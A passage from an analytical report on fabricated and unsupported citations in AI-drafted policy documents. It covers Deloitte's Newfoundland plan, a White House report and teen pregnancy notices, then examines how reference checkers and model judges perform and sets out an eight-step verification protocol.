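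Even the mental health claim passed an easier test than it might seem. Whoever corrected the report already had the sentence and needed a source that agreed with it. That kind of search can find support for a true claim, but it is a poor way to learn whether the evidence as a whole supports it. A fair reviewer would start by asking how common anxiety is among adolescents and report whatever the best surveys found. The replacement figures here are close to the originals, so the harm was probably small.

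The Newfoundland department defended the plan by telling Ricochet that the plan's long-term value lay in a model for forecasting how many workers each occupation would need, and that the false citations had not affected that model. This is plausible, because the reported citations concerned pay, recruitment, virtual care and stress. But a forecast of how many nurses the province needs doesn't show how to get them, and the citations about pay and local recruitment addressed that question.

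The claim that retention payments inherently save money also needs evidence. Suppose, with invented figures, that a health authority pays 1,000 nurses $5,000 each to stay, at a cost of $5 million. If replacing a nurse costs $50,000, the payments save money only if they prevent more than 100 departures. If they prevent 60, the authority avoids $3 million in replacement costs and loses $2 million overall. Most of the money may go to nurses who would have stayed anyway. A real cost-effectiveness study would estimate how many departures the payments prevent, but MacLeod's team never did such a study.

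Deloitte insisted that the errors did not affect its findings. But in its reported statements, it named no real study showing that retention payments or local recruitment would save the province money. Without one, it is hard to judge whether those recommendations should be kept. By contrast, few people would doubt that the pandemic made respiratory therapists' work more stressful, so the citation for that claim may well have been added only for appearance.

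The defence is weakest for the teen pregnancy notices. Removing the five faulty references leaves two that the plaintiffs did not challenge, and the department had acknowledged that little body literacy education existed. By law, most of the money could go only to copying programmes with proven results, so the case for body literacy depended on the claim that it reduces teenage pregnancy.

It is less clear that the officials relied on the studies. At the hearing, the government's lawyer attributed the shift in policy to the incoming administration, so the department might have adopted body literacy even if somebody had caught the false references in draft. In that case, the footnotes would have played no part in the officials' reasoning, although the law required real evidence.

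### How the errors got past review

Deloitte said it used AI to "support" citations, which suggests that it wrote the claims first and then asked for sources to fit them, the risky kind of request described earlier. The teen pregnancy notices may have followed the same order, if the policy came before the studies. Nobody has explained publicly how the White House commission compiled its references.

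The documents then passed through organisations with enough staff to check them. At a minute per title, one person could have searched for the seven articles in the teen pregnancy notices in seven minutes and all 522 White House footnotes in less than nine hours. Ivan Oransky, a co-founder of Retraction Watch, told The New York Times that scientific publishing is supposed to involve several sets of eyes. He said the errors showed that there had been "no good set of eyes on this".

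Reviewers may have read the text without opening the sources. The invented references in the White House report had the right format, reputable journals and realistic DOIs, so they would have passed a style check. Reading the argument wouldn't have exposed them either, because most of the claims were plausible. The false references in the Newfoundland plan were also convincing, with credible titles and the names of real experts.

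Responsibility was also unclear. The White House referred questions about AI to the health department, which did not answer them. In Newfoundland, Deloitte wrote the plan, and the government published it and then asked Deloitte to count the incorrect citations. Deloitte knew the document best, but it had a commercial reason to find few problems. An independent checker would have been more credible, and the province could have hired one for a small fraction of the $1.6 million it paid Deloitte.

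The teen pregnancy case was the only one in which the checkers had both a strong motive and the power to demand an answer. The plaintiffs opened each source because they had lost their grants, and they could put the results before a judge, though checking seven references this way was expensive.

### The cases that nobody has found

These cases became public because someone checked the documents, so they are a poor guide to how common the problem is. The White House report attracted the national press. The Independent examined the Newfoundland plan after a similar scandal in the same province. The teen pregnancy notices threatened organisations that could afford lawyers. A county's plan for home nursing visits might get no such scrutiny, and an invented study in it could go unnoticed for years.

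The error counts also depend on how thoroughly people checked. Talmor checked all seven articles cited on body literacy and found problems with five. The Independent found at least four false citations in a 526-page plan, and Tuquero's count for the White House report was also a minimum. The rates of five in seven (71%) for the teen pregnancy notices and seven in 522 (1.3%) for the White House report therefore don't show that the notices were 50 times as unreliable.

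Some kinds of error are also easier to report. A reporter can show that a study doesn't exist by searching for its title and emailing its supposed author. Noticing that the White House report had confused two editions of a diagnostic manual required knowledge of psychiatry, or at least a close reading of the dates. Fabricated references are therefore probably overrepresented among the known cases, compared with conflations and unsupported citations.

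Careful use also goes unreported, such as when an official drafts a briefing with a model and then checks every source. So these cases can't show what proportion of documents drafted with AI contain serious errors, or whether such documents are worse than those people write without AI.

Future scandals may be harder to detect. The invented titles in these cases are typical of models used without web search, though nobody has established which models the writers used or whether search was on. As officials move to tools that search the web, reporters will have to read the cited papers as well as search for their titles.

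## What automated checks catch and miss

Looking up all 522 footnotes in the White House report by hand would take most of a working day. Software called a reference checker could do it in about ten minutes, at the 1.2 seconds per reference that Naser reports. But reference checkers examine only the reference list, and their false alarms can far outnumber the fabricated references they find.

### How a reference checker works

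Most reference checkers follow roughly the same steps.

| Step | What it catches | What gets through |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Split the reference into title, authors, journal, year and identifier | Missing fields | Nothing yet, but a mistake here can make a real reference look false |
| 2. Look up the identifier and compare the title registered for it | Identifiers that don't exist or belong to another paper | A false reference with a real paper's correct identifier |
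| 3. Search several indexes for the title | Most fabricated references | An invented title that an index lists because other papers cite it |
| 4. Score how closely the titles match | Altered titles | A small change that reverses or shifts the meaning |
| 5. Compare authors, journal and year | Misstated references | A correct reference to an irrelevant paper |
| 6. Send doubtful cases to a person | Real works that no index lists | Anything the software has already accepted |

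The scoring in step 4 needs a threshold. In *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, İlter (2026) counts titles as a match if they are at least 85% similar, and as a partial match from 50% to 85%. The score depends on how many characters differ, so titles on different subjects can score high. For example, "Home nurse visits for heart failure" and "Home nurse visits for renal failure" are about 90% similar. İlter therefore also requires every long word in the cited title to have a close counterpart in the record, which would distinguish these two titles.

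### One reference, step by step

Identifiers are often wrong. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* found that the PubMed number was wrong in 37% of references, more often than any other field.

Suppose a county's briefing cites "Nurse home visits after discharge for heart failure" by Reyes, Okoro and Blum (2022). The title and year are real, and Reyes wrote the paper, but with two people other than Okoro and Blum. The DOI in the citation belongs to a dentistry paper.

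İlter's program splits the reference correctly and finds that the DOI exists. A checker that stopped there would accept the reference, but the program also retrieves the title registered for the DOI, which is about gum disease, and records a mismatch. It then searches two indexes for the cited title and finds an exact match, so it returns "metadata error", meaning a real work with a faulty identifier. This verdict is correct but incomplete, because the program compares authors only when it can't confirm the title and so does not check the names Okoro and Blum.

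Naser's program compares authors, but it combines the result with title and year into one score out of 100. Title similarity counts for up to 60 points, and author overlap and year for up to 20 each. The program labels a reference "confirmed" if it scores 80 or more. The county's reference has the right title and year but only one of three surnames correct, so it scores about 60 + 7 + 20 = 87. Even if all three authors were invented, it would score 80 and be confirmed.

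A checker can avoid this problem by reporting each field separately. CiteTracer, which Li, Lin and Ma (2026) describe in *Source or It Didn't Happen*, accepts a reference automatically only if every field matches a single record. Otherwise, language models classify each difference as harmless, such as an abbreviated journal name, or as a real error. CiteTracer should therefore flag both the DOI and the co-authors.

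No version of these steps would reveal that the trial measured only patient satisfaction.

### How a rate of 17% became 0.14%

Automated checks start by separating the references, and errors at this step can invalidate the later results. In January 2026, İlter published an audit of 50 survey papers about language models. İlter reported that 939 of their 5,514 citations (17.0%) led to no existing work, and called these "phantoms". A reader then asked how that figure fitted the paper's breakdown of errors, and İlter re-examined the data.

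The original software extracted text from PDF files, a process that often loses spaces. Its search pattern for DOIs accepted letters, dots and slashes after the identifier, so if the space after a DOI had disappeared, the software treated the next words as part of it. The lookup then failed, and the audit recorded the identifier as invented. Of the 154 "broken links", 116 had extra text attached and 33 were cut short. These cases were labelled a "confirmed hallucination" in notes in the data.

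The software also treated scraps of tables and captions as citations, which probably explains 208 phantom citations that match no reference in the papers. It extracted no citations from 16 of the 50 papers, but the audit still described its results as covering all 50.

The classification added to the problem by treating a failed lookup as evidence that a work did not exist. İlter had argued that 17.0% was a lower bound because some citations classed as "unknown" were probably phantoms too.

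For the corrected version, published in November 2026, İlter extracted 9,281 references from the files the authors had used to typeset all 50 papers. Software verified 93% of them, and İlter reviewed 326 doubtful cases with Claude's help. Thirteen of the 9,012 references that could be checked were fabricated, a rate of 0.14%.

None of the 13 fabricated references was among the 939 that the first audit had flagged as phantoms, hundreds of which were real. Nine of the 13 were in papers from which that audit had extracted nothing.

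The new software also had trouble finding the 13 fabricated references. It initially labelled 49 references as probable fabrications, but only five of them were. The other eight fabrications had titles close enough to real ones to count as partial matches. Nine of the 13 were what İlter calls chimeric, meaning they combined parts of real publications into one that doesn't exist. One added "with GPT-4" to the title of a well-known paper called "Self-Refine" and listed invented authors, but gave the paper's correct identifier, so looking up the identifier would seem to confirm the reference.

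The 0.14% figure rests on İlter's verdicts, which no second person checked, and on papers from a single field. The software also accepted any reference with a matching title without comparing authors, so the figure misses references that add invented co-authors to real papers. The correction is still a good reason to distrust any high fabrication rate based on PDFs unless someone has checked a sample of the flagged references by hand.

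### Why most alarms can be false

When fabricated references are rare, most of the references a checker flags can be real, even if its error rates are low. Suppose 10 of 1,000 references are fabricated, and a checker flags 95% of the fabricated ones and 2% of the real ones. On average, it flags 9.5 fabricated references (95% of 10) and 19.8 real ones (2% of 990), so only about 32% of the references it flags are fabricated.

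In general, if f is the share of references that are fabricated, c the share of those that the checker catches, and w the share of real references that it wrongly flags:

share of alarms that are right = (f × c) ÷ (f × c + (1 − f) × w)

The same checker gives very different results on different lists:

| Reference list | Share fabricated | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| PubMed Central in 2025, by the higher estimate | 0.27% | 11% |
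| The example above | 1% | 32% |
| References from Claude Opus 4.8 without web search | 21.3% | 93% |

An official therefore needs to know where a reference list came from before deciding what a flag means. A flagged reference is probably fabricated if a model wrote the list from memory, but probably real if a careful researcher compiled it. Deleting every flagged reference in the example would remove about twenty real sources along with nine or ten false ones.

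The fabrication rate was even lower in the *Lancet* audit, *Fabricated citations*, which counted about one in 24,000 of its 97.1 million references as fabricated. A checker that wrongly flagged 2% of real references would have raised about 1.9 million false alarms. Since 91% of the audit's findings were correct, it must have wrongly flagged only about four references in a million.

The 2% in these calculations is generous. Badalova and Mayr tried five free checkers on 104 references from three documents. They had verified 71 of the references by hand and found problems in the other 33, ranging from wrong DOIs to works they could not trace.

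| Tool | Good references wrongly flagged (of 71) | Problem references missed (of 33) |
|---|---|---|
| HalluCiteChecker | 20 | 15 |
| Hallucinator | 28 | 4 |
| CheckIfExist | 34 | 2 |
| RefChecker | 36 | 1 |
| HalRef | 53 | 9 |

RefChecker missed only one problem but flagged half of the good references. At those rates, it would flag all or nearly all of the 10 fabricated references in the list of 1,000, along with about 500 real ones, so only about one in fifty flagged references would be fabricated. Badalova and Mayr attribute the errors to faulty extraction from PDFs, incomplete databases and inconsistent matching. The test covered only three documents, and HalluCiteChecker could do worse on health documents because it searches only arXiv and two computing databases.

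Li and colleagues report much better results with CiteTracer, which correctly classified 97.1% of 2,450 test references and 97.5% of another 1,000 from biomedicine. It also caught 97.1% of 957 fabricated references that two conferences had found in submitted papers. That last set contained no real references, so it can't be used to measure how often the tool raises false alarms. The other two sets do include real references, but the researchers created the errors by altering real entries in controlled ways, which may be easier to handle than a messy reference list from a government PDF.

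An ordinary chatbot may be enough for a first check of references. In a pilot described in *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (2026), Gemini flagged nine of ten invented references in student dissertations. The one it missed had a title closely resembling that of a real work.

### Reports, laws and sources in other languages

Reference checkers do worst on the sources that policy documents rely on most. Research indexes list few documents published outside journals and books ("grey literature"), such as government reports and consultants' slides. Suppose that 300 of the 990 real references in the earlier example are grey literature, and the checker flags everything it can't find. It would then wrongly flag about 314 real references, and only 3% of all the references it flagged would be fabricated.

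İlter had this problem even with computing papers, which cite little grey literature compared with policy briefings. Of the 326 references sent for review, 79 were blog posts, technical reports, theses and similar works that the software had not identified as grey literature. Another 19 were scholarly works missing from the indexes.

The remedy is a third verdict for references that a check can't confirm as real or fabricated. *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, an audit of AI advice on orthodontics, separates references that a completed search did not find from those it could not check because a request failed, and treats neither as proof of fabrication. CiteTracer has a "potential" class for cases such as non-academic sources and different spellings of a foreign name. But Li and colleagues left non-academic sources out of their main benchmark because the tool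 puts them in this class automatically. The class prevents false accusations, but a person still has to check whether a source such as a county report exists.

To check a cited law, a checker needs an official register of statutes and information on which version was in force. Even then, finding that a section exists doesn't confirm that it says what the document claims. *LegalCiteTrust* (2026), a test of Chinese legal research reports, uses language models to judge separately whether a law or case exists, whether the report describes it accurately, and whether it applies. The models agreed well with a legal expert (0.82, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The test shows that models can help check non-English legal sources when they have the source text, but it covers only one legal system.

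A briefing may translate the title of a Portuguese ministry report into English, while the catalogue lists only the Portuguese title. An automated check that compares characters will then give the citation a low score, even if the translation is perfect. A checker should search for the original title and the issuing body, which is harder when the document gives only a translation.

### Asking models instead of an index

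Some methods don't need an index. In *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) proposed checking whether a model gives consistent answers about who wrote a paper. It should name the same authors each time for a paper it has learned about, and different ones for a paper it has invented. They had each model suggest 1,000 titles on computing topics, then asked it in three separate sessions who had written each one. The model scored the overlap between each pair of author lists from 0% to 100%, and the average became the title's score.

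The researchers also asked directly whether each paper existed, repeating each wording of the question ten times. For GPT-4, asking about authors separated real titles from invented ones with an AUC of 0.878, and the best direct question scored 0.887. Combining the two methods worked best.

The method failed when an invented title resembled a real one. GPT-4 made up a book called "Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making". When asked three times who wrote it, the model named Hillier and Lieberman each time. They wrote a real book called "Introduction to Operations Research". Agrawal and colleagues called their methods "only partially reliable and impractically expensive", and acknowledged that consulting an index would be more accurate.

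Agrawal and colleagues drew partly on SelfCheckGPT, an earlier method that compares repeated answers to the same prompt and isn't limited to references. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey, describes an extension called SAC3, which also rewords the question and asks other models. Semantic entropy is a related method. All of these methods have trouble catching a mistake that the model repeats, and *A statistical measure of trust in generative AI* (2026) still lists this as a weakness of the approach.

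Naser's audit tested agreement on a much larger scale, with 69,557 references from ten models. Software confirmed 16.5% of the titles that a single model named, 87.4% of those that two models named, and 95.6% of those that three or more named. When one model received the same request three times, software confirmed 28.6% of the references that appeared in just one attempt and 88.9% of those that appeared in at least two.

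Naser's figure of a 5.8-fold improvement over trusting one model, from 16.5% to 95.6%, overstates the benefit because the 16.5% covers only titles that no other model named, which are the most doubtful. Across the whole dataset, software confirmed 58% of references.

Some prompts may also have skewed the comparison, because they gave the models a list of candidate papers and told them to choose only from it. The dataset's total apparently includes answers to these prompts, since the error rates for both kinds of unrestricted request are well above the overall rate. If the agreement figures include them too, some models agreed because they had the same list.

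The audit also included 3,030 responses to prompts that did not request references and came with instructions not to cite anything. None contained a formal citation, which shows that the models followed the instructions. Naser concludes that models fabricate references because users ask for them, but these responses don't show what models would do if nobody mentioned citations.

Agreement between models probably favours famous papers over the most relevant ones. Models tend to recall papers that their training text mentions often, and two models are likely to have learned about the same ones. The confirmed references in this audit were already cited far more than the typical paper in their fields. Naser didn't report whether references that several models named were more famous than the rest, or more relevant to the question. The way models recall papers makes it likely that they were more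 famous, but gives no reason to expect that they were more relevant.

The county's best evidence may be a neighbouring county's evaluation that at most one model can name. Requiring three models to name the same source would discard that evaluation and keep a well-known national trial that may not apply. Agreement between models from the same company is also poor independent confirmation. Of the titles that GPT-5-mini or GPT-5-nano named, both named 54%, compared with 15% to 25% for most pairs of models.

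Naser also trained a classifier that uses only the text of a reference, including features such as title length and the number of authors. It separated confirmed references from the rest with an AUC of 0.876. On references from language models excluded from its training data, the average AUC fell to 0.834, ranging from 0.672 for Kimi K2.5 to 0.916 for GPT-4o-mini. Unconfirmed references listed fewer authors, and 5% included "et al.", compared with 22% of confirmed ones.

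The classifier was partly learning to recognise incomplete references. Of the references that Naser counted as hallucinated, 58.3% had scores of 65 to 79, just below the threshold, and 71 of the 75 references checked in that range were real. A short author list also lowers the score that decides whether a reference counts as confirmed, so short lists predict failure, as would be expected. Such a classifier could easily flag a government report whose only listed author is an institution.

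### Using models to judge whether a source supports a claim

Checking whether a source supports a claim is harder, because it requires comparing the claim with the source's text. Language models can do this quickly. Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors: GenAI and Erroneous Medical References* reports that GPT-4 agreed with the consensus of a group of doctors on this task more often than the doctors agreed with one another.

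Later tests give a more mixed picture. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had eight models judge 624 pairs of claims and sources on 25 general topics. They had altered about 60% of the claims, for example by changing a number, swapping cause and effect, or naming the wrong organisation. A person reviewed the answer key.

The models rejected about 86% of claims with the subtlest changes and nearly all of those that were the opposite of the truth. But they also rejected between 18% and 47% of the citations that did support their claims. Expensive models were not measurably better than cheap ones. All the claims came from a single long document, and fewer than a fifth of the citations supported their claims, so the rates may differ on an ordinary briefing.

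A judge with these error rates can still save time. If 10 of a document's 100 citations are unsupported, a judge that catches 86% of them and rejects 18% of the good ones will flag about 25 citations, including eight or nine of the unsupported ones. An official who spends 15 minutes on each source could read the flagged ones in about six hours, instead of spending 25 hours on all 100. If the judge rejected 47% of the good citations, the official would have to read about 51 sources.

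Language models used to check claims can also be too lenient. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), a model and human researchers agreed 69% of the time on whether a claim was fully supported. In 85% of the disagreements, the model accepted a claim that the researchers rejected.

The choice of judge can therefore change the result of a study. Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, gave the same AI-written answers to five judges. The share of citations found to be unsupported ranged from about 3% to about 18%. The researchers also tested the judges on 208 claims that people had labelled, with these results for three of them:

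| Judge | Supported claims it accepted | Unsupported claims it rejected |
|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B | 90% | 54% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 92% |
| DeBERTa-NLI | 25% | 97% |

The strict judges flag more citations as unsupported largely because they reject good ones. When one of these three judges flagged a citation, another accepted it 60% to 80% of the time. The rates of unsupported citations that Jeong and Onweller and colleagues found with model judges are uncertain for the same reason, and risky to compare with each other.

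Goo and colleagues tried to control the number of missed errors by adjusting the score threshold for flagging citations. The judge scores each citation, and a low score means weak support. To catch 90% of unsupported citations, the researchers score a set that people have already labelled as unsupported and sort the scores from lowest to highest. If the set has 99 citations, the 90th score becomes the threshold, and the software flags everything at or below it. A new unsupported citation then has at least a 90% chance of being flagged, provided it resembles the labelled ones.

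The researchers first set the software's threshold with easy examples, in which the cited passage had little to do with the claim. At that threshold, the software caught only 37% of harder errors, in which the passage was on the right topic but didn't support the claim. Models that search the web often make this harder kind of error. Setting the threshold with harder examples restores the catch rate, but the software then flags more good citations.

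Automated judges may do better with less text. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), a model compared clinical claims with short quotations from their sources. Its judgments matched one person's on 91.4% of 70 pairs and another's on 88.6%. Automated judges do worse when they also have to name the error. The legal tool in *GANDR* (2026) chose among four verdicts and matched the agreed verdict of two law-trained reviewers 45.8% of the time. It often detected that a claim lacked support but gave the wrong reason, so users have reason to be cautious about such a tool's explanations.

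### Why a conflated organisation passes these checks

Reference checkers can't detect when a document conflates two organisations, because that error is in the text, not the reference list. The five tools that Badalova and Mayr tested compare bibliographic details such as titles, authors, years and DOIs, and these could all be correct for the references cited in the earlier paragraph that merged NICE and NIHR.

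A model that judges whether a source supports a claim can catch some conflated entities. If a briefing says that NICE funds clinical trials and cites a page about NIHR, the names don't match. Leung and colleagues included this kind of error among their altered claims. But in the merged paragraph, the sentence is "It also funds clinical trials", which the NIHR page supports. A model given one sentence and one source at a time can't connect "it" to NICE, which was named three sentences earlier. Metrics that score one fact at a time fail for the same reason.

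Giving the judge the whole paragraph would help only if the judge also identified the body each sentence describes and checked that the source describes the same one. It would also need to distinguish a pilot from the national programme that followed it. If the evaluation of the pilot calls it "the programme", a claim that "the programme cut readmissions by 30%" will match the source word for word even when the claim is about the national programme.

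## A verification protocol for the claims a decision depends on

Software often can't tell whether a paragraph has merged two programmes, so a person has to check. People miss errors too, partly because they check too little and partly because seeing a wrong answer influences their judgement.

### Why ordinary review misses errors

*GhostCite* includes a survey of 94 researchers, mostly in computing. Of the 75 who used AI, 65 (87%) said they always checked a reference from an AI tool, even if it looked perfect. But 39 of the 94 (42%) said they had pasted a reference from the internet without checking it. Someone could honestly give both answers, because the second question covered references from any website and 26 of the 39 said they did this rarely. *GhostCite* nevertheless suggests that respondents may have overstated how carefully they check.

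Thirteen of the 75 AI users said they had cited a paper that AI suggested without reading it in full. Of 84 authors, 38 said they would cite a paper based on its title or abstract if they couldn't get the full text. Among 30 people who had reviewed papers for leading conferences, seven said they checked reference lists carefully, and only two said they frequently followed a DOI link to see whether a paper existed.

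Lack of time is the main reason reviewers give for not checking citations. *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 reviewers in AI and human-computer interaction. About 88% said they lacked time to check whether citations supported the text, and 63% had trouble finding the relevant passage in the source. Of the 188 who consulted their conference's guidelines, only 14 had seen detailed instructions for checking citations. Fewer than 5% of the people invited completed the survey, and those who did may care more about citations than most reviewers.

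More time wouldn't fully solve the problem, because people tend to accept a machine's wrong answer even when they could have found the right one, which researchers call automation bias. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions had all been correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the rest. A few sound citations at the start of a briefing might likewise lead readers to trust the later ones.

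Training people to distrust AI may not be enough to protect them from its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had all completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Those who could consult ordinary advice from ChatGPT-4o scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning. Those whose advice contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

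Citations can make people more likely to accept a wrong answer. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians answer questions about skin disease, then showed them an AI system's answer with its sources. The physicians judged whether each source supported the AI's answer and could then change their own. The system raised overall accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%, but in 48 cases the physician had been right and the AI was wrong. In those cases, physicians kept their correct answer 23 of 25 times when they thought that none of the sources supported the AI, but only 8 of 23 times when they thought that at least one did.

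Chanda and colleagues didn't assign the supportive citations at random, so physicians who already doubted themselves may have been quicker to see support. All these experiments also concern diagnosis, but an official checking a briefing faces a similar situation because the draft supplies both an answer and a source that seems to back it.

### Eight steps

The protocol below applies to claims that would change the decision if they were false. The last column separates evidence about each step from arguments for it.

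| Step | What it catches | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. List the load-bearing claims | Important claims with no source | Reasoning only |
| 2. Open the primary source for each | Fabricated and misstated references | Observational: opening sources exposed the errors in published documents |
| 3. Record the passage, page and identifier | Unsupported citations | Reasoning, with survey evidence that passages are hard to find |
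| 4. Confirm the population, outcome and figure | Unsupported citations that are on the right topic | Observational: studies of medical papers find many such errors this way |
| 5. Keep a register of entities | Entity conflation | Reasoning, with experiments on models but not on people who use a register |
| 6. Have a second person check without seeing the draft | Errors that the first checker accepted | Indirect: trials of physicians who saw wrong AI advice |
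| 7. Delete or re-derive any claim whose source fails | False claims that survive with a new citation | Reasoning only |
| 8. Recheck after every edit made with a model | Errors that editing introduces | Reasoning only |

None of the trials described here tested any of these steps on a policy document. The case for the protocol is that each step addresses a known kind of error, and most take little effort when there are few claims to check.

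### Checking a claim about nurse staffing

Suppose a state health department is considering a rule that no nurse on a medical ward may look after more than four patients. The rule would cost $60 million a year. About 2,000 patients on these wards die within 30 days of admission each year, and the department will pay up to $400,000 for each death a measure prevents. An official has drafted a briefing with a language model, and it contains this sentence:

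"The Safe Wards trial (Hale, Lindqvist and Osei, 2021) showed that a limit of four patients per nurse cut deaths by 12% in the state's hospitals."

A 12% cut would prevent 240 deaths at $250,000 each, so the briefing recommends the rule. Everything in this example is invented.

**Step 1: list the claims.** The official asks what must be true for the recommendation to hold. The list has six items: the 12% effect, the 2,000 deaths, the $60 million cost, the $400,000 limit, the department's legal power to make the rule, and the hospitals' ability to hire enough nurses. The draft gives no source for the last one. If hospitals can't hire the nurses, they may have to close beds to comply.

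It helps to work out how wrong each figure could be before the recommendation would change. At $400,000 per death, the rule has to prevent at least 150 deaths, an effect of 7.5%. If the effect is 12%, the recommendation holds with as few as 1,250 deaths a year, or with any cost below $96 million. An error of a few percentage points in the effect could therefore change the recommendation, but an error of 50 in the number of deaths would not.

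**Step 2: open the primary source.** The DOI leads to a real paper by Hale, Lindqvist and Marsh, but the draft names the third author as Osei. The official corrects the name and keeps reading. If the draft had cited a review or news story about the study, the official would have had to trace it back to the paper.

Many authors skip this step. *sciwrite-lint* (2026) cites a 2003 estimate that authors copied 70% to 90% of citations from other reference lists without reading the original. The estimate is indirect because it is based on how misprints spread from one list to the next.

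**Step 3: record the passage.** The official copies the sentence that contains the 12% figure into a table, with the page number and the DOI. Anyone who doubts the claim can then find the evidence in a minute. This matters because people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify, according to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. Reviewers in Fang and colleagues' survey most often asked for help locating the exact supporting passage.

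**Step 4: confirm what the study measured.** The 12% fall in deaths was among surgical patients. Two lines further down, the paper reports a 4% fall among medical patients, which could be due to chance. The study compared hospitals before and after a limit came in. It wasn't a trial, so something else may have changed at the same time.

Citing a finding without saying which population it covers can do great harm. Fang and colleagues recall a short letter from the 1980s which reported that addiction was rare among hospital patients who received narcotics. Authors have cited it more than 1,700 times, often as evidence that opioids aren't addictive. An analysis published in 2017 found that more than four-fifths of the citations didn't mention that the letter covered only hospital patients, an omission that a title search wouldn't catch.

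**Step 5: fill in the register.** The register has a row for each organisation, programme, study and court case on which the briefing relies.

| Type | Full name | Jurisdiction | Dates | Identifier | Easily confused with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation | Department of Health | This state | Since 1998 | The act that created it | Board of Nursing, which licenses nurses |
| Programme | Safer Wards Programme | This state | Began 2023, no results yet | Budget line 4417 | Safe Wards Study |
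| Study | Safe Wards Study | Neighbouring state | Ran 2016–2019, published 2021 | DOI of the paper | Safer Wards Programme |
| Case | *Hospital Association v. Department of Health* | This state | Decided 2024 | No. 24-307 | No. 22-118, same name, which the association dropped |

Filling in the jurisdiction shows that the study took place in the neighbouring state. The draft had combined it with this state's programme, which has a similar name but no results yet. The last row matters because the 2024 judgment confirmed the department's power to limit staffing, while the earlier case decided nothing.

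The official then goes through the draft and replaces every "it", "the programme" and "the department" that could refer to more than one row of the register with the name of the entity meant. Each fact has to come from a source about the entity its sentence names. Chen and Zhang's experiment suggests why a register might work: models that could not tell namesakes apart by name alone almost always could when given a short description. It is not known whether a register helps busy officials as much.

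**Step 6: Blind second check.** A colleague receives the whole paper and a question based on the decision: "What happened to deaths on medical wards after the limit began?" The colleague writes down an answer with a page number, without seeing the draft or the passage the first official recorded.

This step would help if the first official had stopped at the 12%. That would be an easy mistake, because someone looking for "12%" finds it on the page and feels the check is complete. The colleague, who isn't looking for a particular number, is more likely to read down to the result for medical patients and answer "4%, possibly chance".

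The two officials should settle a disagreement by returning to the paper and pointing to the lines they relied on. This is safer than showing the colleague the draft and asking whether it seems reasonable. In Chanda and colleagues' study, the physicians had already recorded their own answers, and most still abandoned a correct one when a citation seemed to support the AI.

Some evidence from research reviews suggests that a second reader helps. A joint statement by Cochrane and three other organisations cites an estimated 13% risk of wrongly excluding a relevant study when one person screens the abstracts, and suggests using AI as the second reader to reduce it. Software could play a similar role here. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial of 72 physicians who consulted ChatGPT-5.1, with deliberate errors in half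 of the cases. Some also saw the model's usual accuracy on tests and a traffic-light rating of each answer, which averaged the judgments of three other models. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the rest. The colleague should still answer first and look at any automated rating afterwards.

**Step 7: delete the claim or derive it again.** The official deletes the sentence. Changing it to "cut deaths among surgical patients by 12%" would make it true, but the recommendation would still be based on evidence about the wrong wards. The official then looks for every good study of what a four-patient limit does on medical wards, including any that disagree with the draft. If the 4% figure turns out to be the best available, the rule would prevent 80 deaths at $750,000 each, nearly twice what the department will pay, and the briefing can no longer recommend it on these grounds.

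**Step 8: recheck after editing.** The new sentence reads, "In a neighbouring state, deaths among medical patients were 4% lower after a four-patient limit began, a difference that may be due to chance." The official asks a model to shorten the page, and it returns, "A four-patient limit reduces deaths among medical patients by 4%." The edit drops the location and the uncertainty, and presents a difference over time as an effect of the limit. Because the number and the citation are unchanged, a search for changed figures would not catch this. The official has to compare the old and new wording of each claim the decision depends on, or exclude those sentences from the text the model edits.

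### A workshop and a pair of evidence reviews

*Teaching the Atomic Sentence Method for Source-Verified, AI-Assisted Literature Synthesis* (Liu, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes a classroom trial run of a similar procedure with 18 staff from four hospital campuses in Taiwan. The participants uploaded papers to NotebookLM, a Google tool that draws on the user's own documents, and used it to extract statements of no more than 25 words. Each statement carried an author, a year, a page number and a label such as "finding" or "limitation". The participants then checked the statements against the original papers and discarded any that failed, without trying to repair them.

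All 18 completed the workshop, which took about 16 hours over two days, and their median rating was 10 out of 10. Ratings for the time allowed varied most, from 5 to 10. The researchers didn't measure citation accuracy or count the discarded statements, so the study shows that clinicians will accept the training but doesn't show that it prevents errors. Fifteen of the 18 had volunteered, and the workshop was led by the method's developer, who had written a commercial book about the method.

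The method could also miss some conflations. Each statement has to make sense on its own, so the writer must replace "it" with a name. Doing so would have exposed the conflation of NICE and NIHR, but it wouldn't separate two programmes that share a name.

The best available figures on time come from a UK exercise described in *AI-Assisted vs human-only evidence review* (Egan, Leak-Smith and colleagues, 2025). Two junior researchers at the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy, reviewed the evidence on the same question about technology and productivity, one without AI and the other with ChatGPT 4, Claude 2 and two literature search tools.

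| Phase | Hours without AI | Hours with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Finding studies | 23 | 16 |
| Selecting studies | 10 | 14 |
| Analysing them | 34 | 15 |
| Writing the synthesis | 32.5 | 18.5 |
| Revising | 18.25 | 27 |
| Total | 117.75 | 90.5 |

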